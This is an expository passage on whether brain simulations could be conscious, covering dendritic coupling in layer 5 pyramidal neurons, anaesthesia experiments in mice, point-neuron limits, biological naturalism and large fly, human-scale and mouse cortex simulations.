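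If the apical dendrite were a passive cable, a signal from its far end would fade before it reached the cell body. Suzuki and Aru (2025), in *Do psychic cells generate consciousness?*, describe how the neuron gets round this:

1. Inputs to a thin branch at the far end trigger a local electrical event, called an NMDA spike.
2. One NMDA spike is rarely enough to make the cell fire, but several on different branches can together trigger a larger event, a calcium spike, near the point where the apical dendrite divides.
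3. The calcium spike makes the cell body fire a rapid burst.

The two ends are coupled when activity at the far end reliably makes the cell body fire, and decoupled when that activity fades before reaching the cell body. According to dendritic integration theory, coupling matters because these neurons belong to two loops, one among cortical areas and the other between the cortex and the thalamus. Coupling lets activity circulate through both loops, and its content becomes conscious. Without coupling, the cortex can still process a stimulus, but only unconsciously. Aru, Suzuki and colleagues (2019) used the theory to predict, in *Coupling the State and Contents of Consciousness*, that any cortical processing that does not include layer 5 pyramidal neurons is unconscious.

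### Mice under anaesthesia

The main evidence comes from a 2020 study of mice by Suzuki and Larkum. They used light to activate the far ends of apical dendrites in neurons that had been made light-sensitive. The cells fired rapidly in awake mice, but little or not at all under each of three anaesthetics (isoflurane, urethane, and a ketamine-xylazine mixture). Other studies had shown that sensory signals arriving near the cell body could still make such neurons fire under anaesthesia. Decoupling would therefore explain how anaesthetics disrupt feedback in the brain but leave the forward flow of sensory signals largely intact.

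Suzuki and Larkum also decoupled the neurons' apical dendrites from their cell bodies in awake mice, by blocking certain receptors on the dendrites or by silencing part of the thalamus. A later study found that when mice lost consciousness under anaesthesia, layer 5 pyramidal neurons across the cortex began to fire in synchrony, while activity in their apical dendrites decoupled from activity in their cell bodies. The change reversed when the mice recovered.

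Other experiments tested perception in awake mice. In 2016, Takahashi and colleagues trained mice to lick when they detected a faint touch on a whisker. Activity in the apical dendrites predicted whether a mouse would detect a touch near the threshold, and changing this activity changed how often mice detected such touches. When the researchers activated the dendrites with light, mice sometimes licked although nothing had touched them. Bachmann and colleagues interpret these false alarms as illusory experiences. But a lick is a report, and the light could have made the mice more inclined to lick without making them feel anything. People's reports of seeing raise the same problem.

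The anaesthesia results have a similar weakness. Decoupling might be part of unconsciousness itself, or it might only help to cause it, as losing the brainstem's arousal signals does. The experiment in awake mice separated decoupling from the other effects of anaesthetics, but the mice stayed awake. If the theory is right, an awake mouse with decoupled neurons in its touch areas should be unable to consciously feel its whiskers. Testing this would be more informative than trying another anaesthetic.

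Ketamine poses a more specific difficulty. Kordas (2026), in *Cellular and Microcircuit Mechanisms of Anesthetic Disruption of Conscious-State Organization*, reports that people made unresponsive by ketamine later described vivid experiences, unlike people given propofol or xenon. If ketamine decoupled their neurons, as the mixture of ketamine and xylazine did in mice, then experience doesn't require coupling. But the findings may not conflict, because xylazine is itself a sedative and the effects of ketamine vary with the dose. Suzuki and Aru also note that rats and cats without a cortex behave much like intact ones, so some forms of consciousness may not need cortical neurons. The theory is therefore best understood as a proposal about the richer experiences that involve the cortex.

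### What a point neuron leaves out

Most large simulations use point neurons. A point neuron adds up all its inputs, wherever on the cell they would have arrived, and responds to the total. A small example shows why this can't reproduce coupling. Let *b* be the amount of sensory input near the cell body, and let *a* be the amount of feedback at the far end of the apical dendrite. Suppose that a pyramidal neuron fires the following numbers of times in a short period:

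| Sensory input, *b* | Feedback, *a* | Coupled neuron | Decoupled neuron |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |

The numbers are invented, but real layer 5 neurons do amplify their response when the two kinds of input match. (Strong enough input at the far end can also make the cell fire by itself, as the light did in awake mice.)

A point neuron's response is *F*(*w*₁*b* + *w*₂*a*), where *w*₁ and *w*₂ are the strengths of its connections and *F* never decreases as the total rises. To match the coupled neuron in the first two rows of the table, *F*(*w*₁) must be 1 and *F*(*w*₂) must be 0, so *w*₁ is greater than *w*₂. But then 2*w*₁ is greater than *w*₁ + *w*₂, so the point neuron must fire at least as much in the fourth row as in the third, whereas the coupled neuron fires less. No choice of *F* and connection strengths that matches the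 first two rows will make a point neuron respond more to a moderate signal with feedback than to a stronger one without it.

*Apical amplification* presents a closely related theory that also contrasts pyramidal neurons with point neurons. According to this theory, feedback to a pyramidal neuron amplifies a signal without becoming part of the message, whereas a point neuron mixes the feedback with the signal.

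A builder could solve the problem by giving each simulated neuron two or more compartments, or by replacing it with a small network of simpler units. In 2021, Beniaguev, Segev and London found that an artificial network with five to eight layers could closely predict when a detailed model of a layer 5 pyramidal neuron would fire. When they removed the NMDA receptors from the detailed model, a network with one hidden layer was enough. This suggests that much of what a point neuron misses is due to the dendrites' active responses.

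A simulation can therefore capture the effects of coupling without anything shaped like a dendrite. It can treat each neuron as a single component in Chalmers's sense, as long as the component's rule distinguishes between the two kinds of input. His silicon chips would have to make the same distinction.

Whether reproducing the effects of coupling is enough depends on why coupling matters. Suzuki and Aru suggest that it could control which activity ignites the global workspace. If so, any mechanism that has the same effect on the neuron's output would be enough. They also suggest that coupling could control how the cortex integrates information, as defined by integrated information theory. Under that theory, a system's internal causes matter as well as its outputs, so matching the neuron's output may not be enough. Either way, the dendritic proposal is a good reason to doubt that a simulation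 made of point neurons would be conscious, but it is not an argument against more detailed simulations.

### Functions that only biology can perform

Some researchers doubt that more detail would help. *What biology can, and cannot, tell us about conscious AI* (2026) describes biological naturalism as the view that consciousness occurs only in the right kind of biological system. Biology might be necessary because nothing else can perform some function that experience requires, or it might be necessary even if something else could perform every function of the brain. Pelczar, in *A Liberal View of Consciousness and Cognition*, attributes the first claim to the philosopher Rosa Cao and the second to Block.

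One reason to take Cao's claim seriously is that neurons do more than send signals across synapses. Some release nitric oxide, a gas that passes through cell membranes and affects nearby cells that the neuron isn't connected to. A chip with only electrical contacts could not do this. Chalmers would reply that the chip must perform every function that matters, and so must release the gas if necessary. But as engineers add the ability to release and absorb chemicals, respond to temperature and grow new connections, the chip becomes more like a cell, and it may turn out that only a cell can do everything a neuron does.

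This is a bigger problem for replacing neurons in a living brain than for simulating a whole brain in software. A program doesn't need to release real gas, because simulated nitric oxide can affect simulated neurons. If biology matters only for its functions, a builder can try to include them by simulating the brain in finer detail, perhaps down to individual molecules. Whether a function performed within the program counts is part of the dispute over whether a computer has the brain's organisation or only describes it.

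Schwitzgebel, in *Do Computers Have the Wrong "Substrate" for Consciousness?*, separates two versions of biological naturalism in a similar way and finds neither entirely compelling. In one version, computers lack something, such as a metabolism, that a system needs to achieve the right broad abilities, such as long-term memory or the flexible use of words. A simulation that had no metabolism but could remember, reason and converse as a person does would be strong evidence against this version, because it would show that those abilities do not require a metabolism.

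### Metabolism, electrical fields and life

The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith thinks the usual way of asking how a physical system could be conscious leaves out what living systems are like. A cell constantly takes in energy and uses it to maintain itself, and even simple organisms sense and respond to their surroundings as part of staying alive. Godfrey-Smith argues in *Mind, Matter, and Metabolism* that it makes sense for experience to be based in cognitive processes of this kind. A computer also uses energy, but its program does not have to maintain the hardware.

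Godfrey-Smith (2023) is also interested in activity on a much larger scale. Neurons together produce electrical rhythms and fields that extend across many cells and can slightly alter when the neurons fire. A computer can store numbers that describe such a field, but its own electrical activity has quite a different pattern. Godfrey-Smith thinks that nervous systems are special and that their biological properties probably matter to consciousness. Many animals, possibly including flies, have these properties. He does not rule out a conscious artificial system, but he concludes that a serious candidate would need different hardware from today's computers.

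Metabolism is unlikely to be the awareness mechanism. The patient's visual neurons were metabolising both when the patient recognised the World Trade Center and when the patient missed it, and so were the neurons of the cerebellum. At most, every conscious system might need metabolism, while the awareness mechanism determines which of the system's processes are conscious. Electrical fields are a better candidate because they can change from one trial to the next. A simulation could include their effects on firing, but that would not be enough if the fields also contribute to experience in some other way.

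The neuroscientist Seth develops a related view in the 2025 article *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*. Seth challenges the assumption that the right computations are sufficient for consciousness and argues that consciousness depends on our nature as living organisms. Software can run unchanged on different hardware, but the activity of neurons is hard to separate from their physical makeup. Their activity changes their structure, and their structure and energy supply affect their activity. On Seth's account, the brain continuously predicts and regulates the state of the body, and the most basic experiences, such as moods and the feeling of being alive, arise from this regulation. The regulation serves to keep the organism alive and extends down to the chemistry of individual cells.

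If Seth is right, perhaps no level of detail would be enough to make a simulation conscious. Adding a simulated body and metabolism would not satisfy him, since neither would keep anything alive. A functionalist can reply that the simulated body would keep the simulated person alive, in the sense that the person would die in the simulation without it. Nor does the fact that human feelings evolved to regulate a living body show that they could exist only in one. Feathers may have evolved to keep animals warm, but they now help birds to fly. Seth considers artificial consciousness more plausible in systems that are more like brains or more like living things. A detailed brain simulation would meet only the first of these criteria, since it would be organised like a brain but would not be alive.

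In 2026, Milinkovic and Aru defended an intermediate position that they call biological computationalism. They accept that consciousness depends on computation but think it may require the kind that brains perform. This kind combines discrete events, such as spikes, with continuous changes. Its processes at different scales are inseparable, and the need to use energy efficiently shapes how it works. A machine could perhaps compute this way without being made of living cells. *Artificial Intelligence as an Opportunity for the Science of Consciousness* (2025) objects that Milinkovic and Aru have not fully established why these features should be part of consciousness itself rather than features it merely happens to have in animals. This objection applies to most of the views in this group. They identify real differences between brains and computers, but brains differ from computers in countless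 ways, most of which presumably have nothing to do with experience.

### Block on roles and realisers

Block's 2025 paper, *Can Only Meat Machines Be Conscious?*, goes further than Cao. It distinguishes a computational role from whatever realises it. Part of a neuron's role, for example, is to pass on a signal when its inputs reach a certain level, and it does so by means of ions, membranes and neurotransmitters. Most current theories of consciousness concern only roles. Block argues that they neglect the possibility that the biological realisers are necessary too. (This is a development of his earlier suggestion that experience might be like the water in a hydraulic computer.)

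Block gave one reason for this view in a 2022 post that Pelczar quotes. Every system that we are sure is sentient processes information mainly by converting electrical signals into chemical ones and back, and Block thinks it would be foolish to assume that this is unimportant. This is a reason for caution, but those systems are all animals with common ancestors, so they share many other features, including DNA and cells full of water. We can't tell from their similarity alone which of these features matter for sentience.

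A functionalist can also ask why Block's realisers are not just more roles at a finer grain. The release of a neurotransmitter depends on the level of calcium in the cell, and a program could simulate that too. *Does consciousness require biology?*, a post on the blog SelfAwarePatterns, reports that Block acknowledges this worry and replies that at some lower level we will reach something that is not computational. This is probably true, but it is also true of a computer, whose transistors are made of atoms. Block therefore needs a reason to think that the non-computational level in a neuron can support experience and the one in a transistor cannot. He doesn't claim to know which realisers matter, only that nobody has ruled them out.

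His distinction also affects which systems we should regard as likely to be conscious. Sophisticated machines are better candidates than simple animals if roles matter most, but if realisers matter most, a simple animal with neurons may be conscious even though a far more intelligent machine is not. A whole-brain simulation is the extreme case, because it would have all of a person's computational roles and none of their biological realisers.

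Block's claim therefore gives a builder no reason to prefer a finer simulation, because even a program that tracked every molecule would only reproduce more functional roles. The claim would also be difficult to test because, as with Schneider's chip test, an exact functional replacement would leave the person's reports unchanged.

*In Search of a Biological Crux for AI Consciousness* (Saad, 2024) questions whether a link between consciousness and biology would determine if artificial systems can be conscious. The answer would depend on the link. If consciousness requires metabolism, for example, somebody might build a machine that metabolizes. But a program running on an ordinary computer still couldn't be conscious if the metabolism has to be real.

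### What the largest simulations contain

Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, distinguish a simulation, which matches a brain's outputs, from an emulation, which does so by implementing the same internal causal dynamics at a chosen level of detail. Their example is a language model trained on somebody's diary. It might imitate the writer well, but if asked about a childhood memory that was not in the diary, it would probably invent an answer. An emulation would either retrieve the memory or report that there was none.

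Functional isomorphs would be emulations in this sense. Existing models fall well short of that, though some are very large. In 2024, Philip Shiu and colleagues published a model of the fruit fly's brain based on a nearly complete map of its connections. The same year, Lu and colleagues reported a network with as many neurons as a human brain. In 2025, a Japanese and American team simulated a whole mouse cortex on the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku.

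| Model | Neurons | Connections | Type of neuron | What the researchers examined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fruit fly brain | More than 125,000 | About 50 million | Point neurons | Circuits for feeding and grooming |
| Human-scale network | Up to 86 billion | Up to 47.8 trillion | Point neurons | Similarity to brain scans, and a visual task |
| Mouse cortex | About 9 million | 26 billion | Neurons with many compartments | Whether such a detailed simulation could run |

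In the fruit fly model, each neuron's voltage rises with its input, leaks away over time and resets after the neuron fires. These rules were enough to predict which neurons respond to sugar and which ones trigger feeding movements. Many of the predictions were correct when researchers tested them in real flies. This is evidence that a map of connections can explain a good deal of behaviour with little detail about what happens inside each cell.

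It is much less informative about awareness. Flies have no cortex and therefore no layer 5 pyramidal neurons, so dendritic integration theory, which was developed for mammals, implies nothing definite about them. On Godfrey-Smith's view, the model of a fly's brain has none of the biological properties that matter, though a living fly has some of them.

The human-scale network, by contrast, is as large as a human brain, but most of its detailed wiring is statistical because brain scans cannot show which neuron connects to which. Its activity at rest resembled that of a real brain as measured by fMRI. But fMRI averages over huge numbers of neurons and several seconds, so the resemblance would not show whether the network contained a monitor or feedback that worked as it does in a person. The network also leaves out dendritic coupling because it uses point neurons.

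The mouse simulation comes closest to the necessary detail. The Allen Institute says in *One of world's most detailed virtual brain simulations* that it represents the flow of ions and the changes in voltage within many compartments of each neuron's branches. For coupling, the far ends of the dendrites would also need the right channels to produce NMDA and calcium spikes, and the receptors that let the thalamus control whether these spikes reach the cell body. A simulation of the cortex alone doesn't include the thalamus. This one also represented a cortex at rest, so the simulated mouse had no stimulus to detect or miss. Anton Arkhipov, one of the researchers, told GeekWire that the project had shown that such a model was technically feasible, but that creating one "does not mean that such a model is complete or accurate".

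Much of the missing information would be hard to obtain. Zanichelli and colleagues report that electron microscopy, the source of nearly all detailed maps of neural connections, shows very little about which receptors and ion channels a neuron has. Even a perfect map of the connections in a mouse's cortex would therefore not show how strongly the two ends of each pyramidal neuron were coupled. Most models also omit neuromodulation, in which chemicals such as acetylcholine alter how neurons respond. In the mouse experiments, coupling depended on acetylcholine receptors, so these models may omit what switches the coupling on.

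More detail also requires more computation. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that simulating a mouse neuron takes between 0.3 and 4 million operations a second, depending on whether it is modelled as a single point or as five compartments. They consider it an open question which biological details a faithful emulation needs, and they deliberately do not discuss consciousness.

Researchers have tested proposed awareness mechanisms mainly in much smaller or coarser models. The macaque model that reproduced ignition did not represent individual cells. *Laminar specificity of the auditory perceptual awareness negativity* used a detailed model of a small cortical circuit to study an electrical signal that accompanies hearing a faint sound, and its results were consistent with dendritic integration theory. A useful next step would be to add a thalamus to the mouse simulation, present it with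 faint touches, and compare its responses when the two ends of its neurons are coupled and when they are decoupled. If only the coupled version detected the touches as real mice do, this would support the idea that coupling is necessary for awareness of touch, although it could not show that the simulated mouse felt anything.
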